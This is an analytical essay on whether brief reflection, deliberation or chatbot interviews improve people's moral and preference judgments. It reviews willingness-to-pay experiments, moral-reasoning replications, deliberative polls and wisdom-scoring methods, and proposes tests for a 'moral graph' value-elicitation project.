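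Fischhoff warned that interviewers who assume people already have an answer may record a first guess as a settled value, while those who assume they don't may push a perspective on someone whose view was already clear. For an unfamiliar question, a conversation that openly helps a person form a view may be the best method, which is a point in favour of the moral graph's interview. But a newly formed view depends on what the person had to work with and how much time they had.

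### A night to think

Economists have studied the effect of time because governments and charities want to know what people would pay for things that aren't yet on sale. When a survey describes such a thing and asks, people tend to name a higher amount than they would really pay.

In 1992, Dale Whittington and colleagues published an experiment on water supply in Anambra State, Nigeria. Interviewers described public taps and private connections, then asked half the respondents straight away what they would pay and gave the other half a night to think about it. Those given the night offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections. In group interviews afterwards, the researchers found no sign that people had used the night to work out a strategic answer.

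*Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) brought together four later studies on new vaccines against cholera and typhoid. The final samples were 559 households in Kolkata, 591 people in rural Bangladesh, 991 households in Beira, Mozambique, and 400 in Hue, Vietnam. In the simplest version, the interviewer explained the vaccine, left a card with the main points, and came back the next day with a price.

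On average, people who had a night to think would pay 41% less for their own vaccination and 28% less for their household's. The 41% drops to 36% without the estimate for Hue, where the statistical model implied that people would have to be paid to take one of the vaccines. Many of the individual comparisons could be due to chance, but in nearly all of them, people who had the night to think would pay less.

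The lower answers are probably better, meaning closer to what people would do with their own money. Cook and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no vaccine to sell, but they did look for other signs of improvement. In Kolkata, 86% of people who had overnight to think about the cholera question felt very certain of their answer, compared with 68% of those who didn't. There was no difference for typhoid.

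In Hue, people made a series of choices between vaccines. Of the 200 who answered immediately, 22 contradicted themselves at least once, for instance by preferring a worse vaccine at the same price, compared with 14 of the 200 who had a night to think. The researchers call this difference significant, but a standard one-sided test of the two proportions gives about an 8% probability of a gap at least that large by chance. The first group also contradicted themselves less when they could revise their answers overnight, which is somewhat reassuring.

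The most convincing sign of improvement comes from a study of sanitation in the Philippines. Interviewers named a price and then adjusted it, and people who heard a higher first price offered to pay more. This effect disappeared when people had time to think. The researchers had chosen the first price, so it was no reason to value a sewer more highly, and answers unaffected by it are better on almost any theory.

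### Twenty minutes at the kitchen table

These people had a whole night to think about the vaccine, but across the four sites they spent an average of 37 minutes on it, with a median of 20. Depending on the site, between 2% and 11% gave it no thought. The typical respondent therefore thought about the vaccine for only slightly longer than a moral graph session lasts.

People who thought for longer didn't give noticeably different answers from those who thought for less time, as they should have if the minutes spent thinking were what mattered. Conversation doesn't seem to explain the result either. Across the sites, 69% of people talked to their spouse, but the effect also appeared among those who had talked to nobody, and discussion seemed, if anything, to make people want more vaccines.

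The remaining explanation is the interview itself. A visitor who spends up to half an hour in someone's home describing a vaccine makes it seem unusually important, and the person may not think about other expenses, such as rent, until the next morning. They may also want to please the visitor. Cook and colleagues suggest both explanations.

If this is right, it is the most useful result in the literature for a project like the moral graph. The chatbot gets a participant to concentrate on one value, praises the answer, turns it into an attractive card, and immediately asks for approval. Extending the conversation from 15 minutes to 40 might only strengthen the effect of these steps. Letting the bus driver close his laptop and decide the next day could help more, even if he thought about it only while washing up.

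A study of sanitation in Ghana, however, found no robust effect of extra time. The vaccine researchers interviewed the people without extra time first, to stop neighbours from talking about the survey, so something besides the extra time could have changed between the two rounds. Also, somebody who offers too much for a vaccine can remember the school fees, but moral questions often have no clear counterpart to those fees. It isn't obvious what the bus driver would remember about pastors. He might think of one he didn't trust, or think of nothing and give the same answer.

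People can become less certain after more thought. In a 2002 study on wild goose conservation, some people discussed the question in groups and met again a week later. More than a third changed their answers during the week, and they ended up less certain than people interviewed once and alone. This could be a sign of better judgment, since people who have heard several sides often have more reasons to be unsure.

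Asking people the same question again after a delay doesn't show whether they have reflected on it. Six months after an interview about reducing flood risk, 80% of the Bangladeshi respondents researchers reached again said they would answer the same way. They may have thought the question through, or they may have had the same first reaction twice.

### Two minutes with an argument

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reports the most encouraging experiment for moral questions. The experiment used a story in which an adult brother and sister agree to have sex and nobody is harmed. Most people condemn this and keep condemning it even when they run out of reasons.

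Participants read an argument defending the siblings. The strong version said that disgust at incest evolved because it prevented birth defects, so it is a poor guide when the couple use contraception. The weak version said that the siblings' lovemaking would add to the amount of love in the world. Some participants answered straight away and others had to take time to reflect first. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had the extra time.

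This result would support short sessions. If two minutes are enough for people to tell a good argument from a bad one, fifteen should be plenty. It would also mean that voters who rush through the moral graph's stories can't be expected to notice a weak one.

Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with Czech students in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) and didn't get the same result. They fixed their methods in advance and recruited 347 people the first time and 717 the second, many more than the original experiment had. In the first attempt, neither the quality of the argument nor the two minutes of reflection made a difference. In the second, the strong argument did slightly better, with or without time to reflect. They conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the participants.

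Perhaps more troubling, people who read a serious argument ended up with almost the same opinion as people who read a silly one. Opinions about incest may be especially hard to change, and the bus driver may well be more open-minded about pastors. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that ordinary readers can tell good moral reasoning from bad in a couple of minutes.

Other experiments vary what people think about rather than how long they have. In Paxton and colleagues' other main experiment, participants first solved three short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Afterward, people were more willing to accept a harmful act in a moral dilemma if it led to a better outcome. By contrast, Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning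 enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

Both groups of participants were reflecting, but the puzzles moved people towards judging by outcomes, while the request for reasons moved them towards judging by rules. Someone has to decide what people in a session reflect on, and that decision can affect the judgments they reach.

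### Reflection on philosophers' cases

Philosophers have a similar dispute about their own methods. They test theories against judgments on imaginary cases, and surveys show that ordinary people often judge these cases differently from philosophers. A common reply is that survey answers are snap judgments, and that people would agree with philosophers if they thought carefully.

Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this reply in five experiments with just over 1,800 people. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, while many other people say she does.

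The researchers tried to make people think harder in four ways. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, about twice as long as a leisurely reading takes. Some expected double pay for a correct answer, some knew they would have to explain their answers, and some solved a math puzzle first. Only two of the 18 comparisons with people who simply answered showed any sign of a difference, and in both, the people pushed to think harder agreed with the philosophers slightly less. People who took longer on their own gave the same answers as people who were quick.

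The experiments were large enough to detect moderate effects, though they could have missed small ones. But the cases concern knowledge, belief and what names refer to, and nobody's feelings or interests depend on the answers. Kneer and colleagues mention a 2003 experiment on moral blame in which people did change their assessments when asked for their most rational, objective judgment.

Kneer and colleagues also tested only what they call a thin kind of reflection, which means paying attention and making an effort. Some philosophers have a more demanding kind in mind. Antti Kauppinen, for instance, thinks that finding out what somebody really judges takes a dialogue in which the questioner varies the examples and draws out what each answer implies. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

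The moral graph's interview is much closer to Kauppinen's dialogue than to a 60-second wait. Participants are asked what lies behind their answers, and sometimes for a story from their own lives. So the failure of the short delays doesn't show that the interview fails too. But voting on the stories is much more like what Kneer's participants did, because a voter reads a paragraph and picks an answer, with nobody to vary the example.

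### Biases that survive expertise

Even if people keep their answers, thinking longer might make them less sensitive to irrelevant details of how a question is presented, as it did with the opening price in the Philippines. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, looked for this effect in professional philosophers. One of their cases was a version of a puzzle about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. People tend to prefer the cautious programme if they read how many it will save, and the gamble if they read how many will die, although the numbers are the same. The other was the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley.

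The philosophers' answers depended on the wording and order of the cases at least as much as other academics' did. Making them wait and encouraging them to imagine the case differently or describe it in other words didn't reduce these effects.

In an earlier experiment, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the same two researchers found that the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. This matters for the argument that participants bring years of prior reflection to a short session, because few people have thought about moral dilemmas for longer than professional ethicists, and the order could still change their principles. A nurse's lesson from twenty years of work may be more robust than a principle about trolleys, because she has tested it while caring for patients. But moral graph participants also judged three stories in a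 row, and nobody has reported whether the order made a difference.

| Experiment | Extra time | What people judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittington and colleagues, Nigeria | One night | What to pay for water | Offers fell by about a third |
| Cook and colleagues, four countries | One night | What to pay for vaccines | Offers fell by 41% for oneself and 28% for the household, on average |
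| Paxton and colleagues | A short period of reflection | Incest, after an argument | Only those with time preferred the strong argument |
| Herec and colleagues, two replications | Two minutes | The same | Time made no difference |
| Kneer and colleagues | 40 to 60 seconds | Cases about knowledge, belief and names | Almost no change |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | A forced delay | Trolley and disease cases | Framing and order mattered as much as before |

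The difference in time can't fully explain why the experiments at the top of the table had different results from those at the bottom, because people given a night spent little of it thinking. The villagers and city dwellers also had new things to consider once the interviewer had left. They could look at their budget, ask their family, or notice that they had been carried away. Someone who waits a minute in front of a screen has the same few sentences as before and no new reason to read them differently.

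How much a person already knows about their own opinion probably matters too. A household that has never bought a typhoid vaccine has to work out its answer for the first time, so it has plenty to revise, whereas most people have already made up their minds about incest. None of this is firmly established, because no experiment varied the length of the delay, the new information and the topic separately. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, a review of the wider research, finds reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgment, but it also concludes that the role of reflection may depend on other factors that researchers haven't yet identified.

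### Whole weekends

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people information and discussion as well as time, over days rather than minutes.

At the first British deliberative poll, in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. About half knew at the start that Britain had more prisoners than any other country in Western Europe, and about four in five knew it by the end. This gain in knowledge is the easiest change to call an improvement, because the answers can be checked.

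In a larger American example, America in One Room, 523 registered voters from across the country met in Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin and his co-authors reported in 2021 that participants moved towards each other on many of the issues that most divide the parties. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

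These changes are much larger than any in the experiments on individuals. The control group makes it unlikely that the news that month caused them. But whether the new opinions are better depends on what one thinks of the policies. A fall in polarization doesn't show that they are better, since two sides can move closer together even when one of them was right to begin with.

A citizens' assembly usually takes even longer. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 is the closest comparison with the moral graph because it spent five weekends on abortion. Its 99 members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women describing their own experience. At the end of those weekends, 64% voted that abortion should be available for any reason, normally up to some stage of pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

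We can't compare the answers directly, because the assembly recommended a law, while participants in the moral graph say what a chatbot should consider. We also can't tell from the final votes how many assembly members had changed their minds. Still, an assembly member had months between the first weekend and the last to hear a view, dislike it, and think it over, while the bus driver has only one sentence from a fictional girl and a few minutes with GPT-4.

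### Group pressure and fading effects

Talking to other people can also make judgment worse. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together around 60 people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups of like-minded people discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After about 15 minutes on a topic, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in the views members gave privately. Views within each group also became more alike.

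Fishkin replies that deliberative polls are designed to prevent this. The groups are mixed, a moderator keeps anyone from dominating, and participants fill in their final questionnaires in private, without having to agree. He and several colleagues later looked for the distortions that critics had predicted in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to move towards the opinions of their more privileged members.

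The method's inventor helped do this analysis, but the amount of data is impressive. The two findings are compatible, since a moderated weekend with people who disagree can be a good form of deliberation even if fifteen minutes with people who already agree is a bad one. Moral graph participants never meet, so they are safe from group pressure but also never hear anyone object.

Another worry is that the effect wears off when participants go home to the same newspapers and friends. Fishkin and his colleagues followed up with the America in One Room participants about a year later and found that they still differed from the control group in how they planned to vote and how they actually voted in 2020. The researchers attribute this to the weekend having made people more engaged in politics. But people can stay engaged in politics without keeping the more considered opinions they formed on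 issues such as immigration.

### Time, information and discussion

A weekend of deliberation combines many influences, so a change of opinion doesn't show which of them caused it. A few researchers have tried to separate their effects.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, where 12 people spent four days considering the future of a road through a rainforest. They surveyed the jurors at several points and found that most of the change in their views came before the formal discussion, while they were visiting the site, reading and listening to witnesses. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in people's heads. This fits the vaccine studies, in which people changed their answers even if they had talked to no one. But 12 people is a very small sample, and the jurors surely chatted during the visits.

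A cleverer experiment, in New Haven, Connecticut, had participants in a deliberative poll discuss two local questions, whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. The researchers randomly decided which question each group discussed first and surveyed everyone halfway through. Discussion changed opinions on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, but had little effect on opinions about the airport, which people had been arguing about for years. Since all the participants had spent the same amount of time at the event, time alone can't account for the difference. Fischhoff would have predicted this, because people already had an answer about the airport but had to work one out about tax sharing.

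This evidence suggests that information and discussion change people's answers mostly on unfamiliar questions. How a chatbot should behave is an unfamiliar question to almost everybody, so the answers people give in a short value-elicitation session about AI are the kind most likely to change if they learn more. Collective Constitutional AI has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because its voters got no background material and discussed nothing. Its filter for familiarity with generative AI may have helped a little.

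People's views are probably more settled on some of the moral graph's three questions than on others. Many participants have children or once refused to do homework themselves, so their views on how to handle a child who won't do homework may be fairly settled. People often have firm opinions about abortion law but may never have considered what to say about abortion to a girl they don't know. Hardly anyone has a settled view of how a chatbot should describe the weapons at a riot. If longer reflection changed the graph, it would most likely do so on that last question.

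### Asking again the next day

Klingefjord and colleagues don't report asking their participants again after more time to think, and no other study seems to compare a moral graph with the same people's later views. The claim that a short session reaches people's deeper values has therefore not been tested directly.

A first test would be cheap to run online, because researchers would only have to send participants a second link. Economists who interview people in their homes have to pay somebody to visit twice, which Cook and colleagues think is one reason so few of them allow time to think. Researchers could interview participants online and show them their card, then leave the stories until the next day. Some people wouldn't come back, so the researchers would have to check that those who did were similar to those who didn't.

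Splitting participants into four groups at random would also show which ingredient matters.

| Group | Before voting on the stories | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing further, as in the original trial | |
| Overnight | A night with the cards and stories | Time away from the chatbot |
| Overnight with information | The same, plus a page of relevant facts | Information |
| Overnight with discussion | The same as the overnight group, plus a moderated talk with a few people who disagree | Other people's reasons |

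The overnight groups shouldn't vote on the first day, because people who have already given an answer may repeat it. With 500 participants and three votes each, the researchers could measure the difference in average approval between any two groups to within about seven percentage points, if they treat the votes as independent. That would be enough to detect a change as large as the one in the vaccine studies, but not to tell which arrows had changed.

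If the groups voted alike, the project could fairly say that its participants' verdicts don't depend on being asked right after a pleasant conversation, but not that the verdicts were wise, because the people who thought Wanda knew the time were just as consistent. If the groups voted differently, the later votes would deserve more trust only if there were some further reason, such as evidence that voters had corrected a factual mistake, contradicted themselves less, or stopped being swayed by the order of the stories.

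## How wisdom could be measured independently

To show that a session improved people's opinions, researchers need someone other than the participants to judge those opinions by a standard fixed in advance. Psychologists who study wisdom have worked on such standards since the 1980s. They give people difficult problems, record what they say, and train raters to score the transcripts, so the scores don't depend on whether participants feel wiser.

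### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

The best-known method comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning knowledge and judgment about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. Participants practise thinking aloud, then hear about a fictional person with a hard problem and say what the person should consider and do. In one task, a good friend calls to say they have decided to commit suicide. In another, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, a problem similar to the moral graph's question about a girl considering an abortion.

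Raters score each transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria. The last column of the table applies them to the abortion question.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and critical events | What a frightened girl may be hiding, and from whom |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways to give advice, weigh goals and handle conflict | How she could raise the subject, and what to do if it goes badly |
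| Lifespan contextualism | Attention to age, family, culture, past and future | How her age and family affect her options |
| Relativism of values | Tolerance of other people's values, with concern for the common good | She may not share the adviser's view of abortion |
| Uncertainty | Awareness of what nobody can know, and ways to deal with it | The pastor may be unkind, so she needs someone else to turn to |

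The bus driver's first answer, "send her to her pastor", would score badly on all five, even if it happened to be good advice. His second answer, about finding someone experienced whom she trusts, would do a little better.

Baltes and Staudinger generally call a response wise only if it scores above 5 on every criterion. Clinical psychologists, whose work involves discussing life problems, averaged 3.8. To check that the criteria didn't just favour their own profession, the researchers also tested public figures outside psychology whom a panel of non-psychologists had nominated as wise. These nominees did at least as well as the clinicians.

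### How far to trust the scores

The scores are fairly stable. When people retook the test after 12 months, correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .65 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement between raters is more modest. In *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), ten trained students scored 94 Austrians, with two students on each criterion. The correlation between the two raters ranged from .47 for lifespan contextualism to .72 for procedural knowledge. Averaging their scores removes some of the error and gives each criterion a reliability of about .64 to .84. The total over all ten ratings had a reliability of .85, which is good enough for comparing groups, but a single rater's score for one person would not be very reliable.

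It is less certain that the scores measure wisdom. The half of the 94 participants who had been nominated as particularly wise averaged 3.17, against 2.62 for the others, a gap of about half a standard deviation. After Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary, the gap was only marginally significant, so part of it may reflect educated speech. The scores also correlated only weakly (.23 to .30) with three questionnaires on which people rate themselves, though the questionnaires may be partly at fault, since truly wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise.

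The psychologist Monika Ardelt objects that an intelligent person may talk wisely about a fictional problem but act much less wisely in their own life. Baltes and Staudinger accept that they have little evidence about behaviour. This lack of evidence matters less for value elicitation than for most uses of the test, because a chatbot's developers need the bus driver's advice whether or not he lives by it. But they also need to know whether highly rated advice helps the people who follow it, and the scores don't show that either.

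The criteria aren't morally neutral. A participant who is certain that abortion is murder will lose points unless she also shows tolerance for people who disagree. Baltes and Staudinger say that wisdom doesn't require full relativism and includes a concern with virtue. Still, researchers who promise to treat religious and secular participants alike would need raters from both groups, and should report scores on the values criterion separately.

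### Wise reasoning

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and his colleagues study how people reason about a particular situation. Their 21-item questionnaire, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, covers five habits: taking other people's perspectives, considering how things might change, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise, and viewing the situation as an outsider would. In *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, participants recalled a recent conflict with a friend or colleague, answered questions that refreshed their memory, and then rated how much they had, for instance, "double-checked" whether their opinion was incorrect.

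Asking people what they did on one occasion leaves less room for self-flattery than asking how wise they are. Grossmann and Weststrate also stress the limits of general self-ratings in *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of the field. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* reports that the scale's developers also checked it against observers' ratings of wisdom. The scale's items agree closely with one another (above .90), but *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports a correlation of only .48 between scores two years apart, and correlations of .19 to .39 with other measures of wisdom.

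The participants are still reporting on themselves, which is a serious weakness after a chatbot interview. If the chatbot has just mentioned other people's perspectives, the bus driver may honestly report having considered them.

Outside raters can score the same habits. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, participants gave advice on four life dilemmas. Two trained raters, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, scored the advice from 0 to 4 for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. Their agreement ranged from .63 to .92. This method suits value elicitation best because participants who say what a chatbot should consider are also giving advice.

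Psychologists agree more than they used to about what to score. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in 2019 to settle their disputes and proposed a common model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), finds that the main theories converge on sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and integrating perspectives. But these features may not form a single trait that a person shows in every situation. *Wisdom Reconsidered*, by Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, describes the common assumption that they do as largely untested. A study of value elicitation should therefore use several questions and report each feature separately.

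In the moral graph, a new value is "wiser" if a person who holds it no longer needs the old one. None of these measures tests for this, and someone could make that kind of progress without scoring higher on humility. The scores are relevant to the broader public claim that the process brings out a population's wisdom.

### Ten minutes of talk and five minutes alone

The best evidence that a brief session can help is an experiment with the Berlin tasks by Staudinger and Baltes (1996), in *Interactive Minds*. They recruited 122 pairs of people aged 20 to 70 who already knew each other. After a baseline test, they randomly assigned the pairs to five conditions, which Staudinger and Joos (2000) describe in *Interactive Minds*. All participants gave their final answers individually.

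| Condition | Before answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion and time alone | 10 minutes with the partner, then 5 alone | 1 standard deviation above the immediate group |
| Imagined discussion | 10 minutes considering what people whose advice they valued might say | 1 standard deviation above the immediate group |
| Thinking alone | 10 minutes | Significantly below the first two |
| Discussion only | 10 minutes with the partner | No different from the immediate group |
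| Immediate | Nothing | |

A gain of one standard deviation is large. It means the average person in the two best conditions scored higher than about 84% of those who answered immediately. With roughly 49 people in each condition, the true gain could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations, or a little outside that range because partners influence each other.

The gain would not make most people wise by the Berlin standard. In the Austrian sample, a standard deviation was about one point, so someone starting at 2.6 would reach about 3.6, well short of the required 5. The experiment therefore supports only a comparative claim, but its sessions were no longer than the moral graph's.

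But ten minutes of discussion had no effect by itself. Staudinger and Joos think people needed the five minutes alone to work through what they had heard. Perhaps some people also left things out of their answer because they had just said them to their partner. Under either explanation, the moral graph's session looks more like the discussion-only condition, because the participant talks to a chatbot and then immediately gets a card to approve.

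The imagined-discussion condition is more encouraging. The chatbot sometimes asks about a person the participant admires. If the bus driver then spends a few minutes imagining what his old priest or his sister would say to the girl, he is doing roughly what the successful participants did. But one question in a longer interview is a weaker prompt than ten minutes set aside for an imagined discussion.

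Other differences make it harder to apply the result to chatbots. Participants discussed the problem itself with somebody they knew, who had a life and opinions of their own, whereas the moral graph's interviewer mostly asks about the participant's own criteria. Raters in the experiment scored what people said in their own words, but GPT-4 writes the values card. Participants also didn't choose between stories, so the experiment doesn't test whether the graph's arrows point toward wiser values.

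Scores may also have risen partly because imagining other people's advice leads someone to mention more points of view, which the raters reward. But if that were the whole explanation, a real discussion should have raised scores as well. The experiment also measured performance only on the day. Staudinger and Joos describe the gain as the activation of wisdom-related knowledge, so participants may have used more of what they already knew without learning anything lasting. That would be enough for a project that only needs good answers from them.

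### WiseLLama-8B

A second way to test the moral graph is to train a model on it and see whether the model gives better advice. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that they didn't yet know whether users would prefer such a model.

In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, Klingefjord wrote that the team would next generate synthetic data based on its theory of moral learning, train an open model on it, and ask crowd workers to evaluate the model qualitatively. He promised a model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. In his two-sentence final report on the site, he wrote that the funding came from other sources and referred readers to the institute's newsletter, but gave no results.

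The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* appeared in 2024. According to its model card, the team started from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and collected or generated harmful, heavy and exploratory user questions. They then used a series of prompts to have a language model work out what to attend to in each user's situation and write a reply. They trained WiseLLama on these conversations, first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse replies. WiseLLama also labels parts of its replies with the value behind them. In one example, it labels a sentence about the rush of extreme sports with a value about feeling fully alive.

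The card contains no evaluation results, and the institute says in it that no paper accompanies the model. The institute presents the labels as making the model's decisions transparent, but a model can attach a plausible value to a sentence it would have written anyway.

The card also doesn't mention the moral graph or any participants. The values come from the prompts, and the institute warns that the model's understanding of values rests on synthetic data. So if WiseLLama gave excellent advice, that might show that a language model can supply good considerations without asking anyone, but it wouldn't show that short sessions had collected anything wise from the public.

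To find out what the participants contribute, researchers could train three models in the same way: one on the graph's highest-ranked cards, one on its lowest-ranked cards, and one on cards that a language model wrote without interviewing anyone. Raters would compare the models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. If the first model did no better than the third, the participants would have added little to the advice, although their involvement might still make it more legitimate.

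### A language model as judge

Trained raters are slow and expensive, so a language model could be used instead to judge which of two answers is wiser. The check is independent only if the answers were not written by the same model or a close relative. GPT-4 wrote the moral graph's cards and stories, and a GPT-4 judge could favor them simply because they match the style it associates with wisdom. Instructions taken from the institute's own theory would also make the judge less independent, because it would then be measuring how well an answer fits the theory.

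Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems particularly struggle with humility, perspective-taking and adapting to context, qualities that a judge of wisdom has to assess. A system might recognise these qualities in an answer even if it doesn't reliably show them itself, but someone has to check whether it can.

A fairly simple check is to have a model from a different developer use the Berlin manual to score a few hundred transcripts that trained people have already scored. If it agreed with the human raters about as well as they agree with one another, it could serve as an additional rater. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with short, plain answers that people rated highly and long, fluent ones that people rated poorly, to test whether style affects the model's scores. Even if the model passed, its scores would reflect the human raters' idea of wisdom, including any bias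 against firm religious conviction.

### A comparison study

A direct test of short value elicitation would compare it with less and with more. Researchers would recruit 800 people willing to take part in any version, since those who agree to several days of discussion may differ from those who don't. They would then assign 200 at random to each of four groups:

- a survey with no preparation
- the 15-minute chatbot session
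- the same session followed by five minutes alone
- several days of deliberation, run like a deliberative poll

Every participant would answer a comparable question before the session. Afterwards, they would explain in their own words, without a chatbot's help, what ChatGPT should consider when the girl writes to it and why. They would do the same for a question about a subject most people find unfamiliar.

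Trained raters of different politics and religions would score the answers without knowing which group each came from. An editor would first remove remarks that reveal the group, such as "as the chatbot pointed out". Every participant would have the same word limit, because otherwise people who had talked for days might score higher just by writing more. Someone else would count factual errors separately.

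Separately, the raters would score the finished values cards from the chatbot groups, along with cards that GPT-4 had written from the survey answers alone. A card may be better than the bus driver's own account even if his thinking hasn't improved. If the cards based only on survey answers scored just as well, the improvement would come from GPT-4's writing, not the interview.

A month later, a human interviewer would ask everyone the same questions again before showing anyone their earlier answers or cards. *Wisdom in time*, a review of research on wisdom, concludes that many claims about how it develops rest on data from a single occasion. The delay would also show whether any influence from the chatbot had worn off. The votes on GPT-4's stories would need a separate check, the reversed-story test.

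| Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| The session beats the survey in blind ratings, and people stand by their answers a month later | Strong support for a comparative claim |
| The session beats the survey, but people later reject what they said | Weak support, since the better answer may not have been their own |
| Only the session with a pause beats the survey | Support for short sessions, but not for the current design |
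| The cards score higher, but people's own answers don't | The language model improved the text, not the judgment |
| The session does no better than the survey, though participants feel clearer | Evidence against the claim |
| The session produces more factual errors than the survey | Strong evidence against the claim |

The deliberation group shows how much improvement is possible. If the session achieved half of that group's gain in a small fraction of the time, developers would have a good argument for using it. The argument would be stronger if the session also moved answers in the same direction as deliberation did. If deliberation didn't raise the ratings either, the raters might be unable to detect improvement on these questions, and a poor result for the session would be much weaker evidence against it.

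With 200 people in each group, researchers could measure a difference between two groups to within about 0.2 standard deviations. The result for deliberation would be less precise because people who talk together influence one another. A gain as large as the one Staudinger and Baltes found would be easy to detect, but a gain of 0.1 standard deviations would be too small to distinguish from chance.

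Rating would be affordable. Glück and colleagues apparently paid ten raters €300 each for 94 transcripts, or about €32 a transcript. At that rate, scoring three answers from each of 800 people (one before the session, one after it and one a month later) would cost about €77,000. A second question would raise that cost, and several days of moderated discussion for 200 people would probably cost more than the rating.

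The institute could start with the data it already has. Raters who haven't seen the graph could score replies based on each of the graph's 85 cards, and researchers could check whether higher-ranked cards lead to better replies. With 85 cards, a correlation above about .2 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could also rebuild the graph from random samples of 50, 100 and 250 participants and have raters score the winning values in the same way. If the winning values from 50 participants scored as well as those from all 500, that would cast doubt on the claim that more participants yield wiser values.
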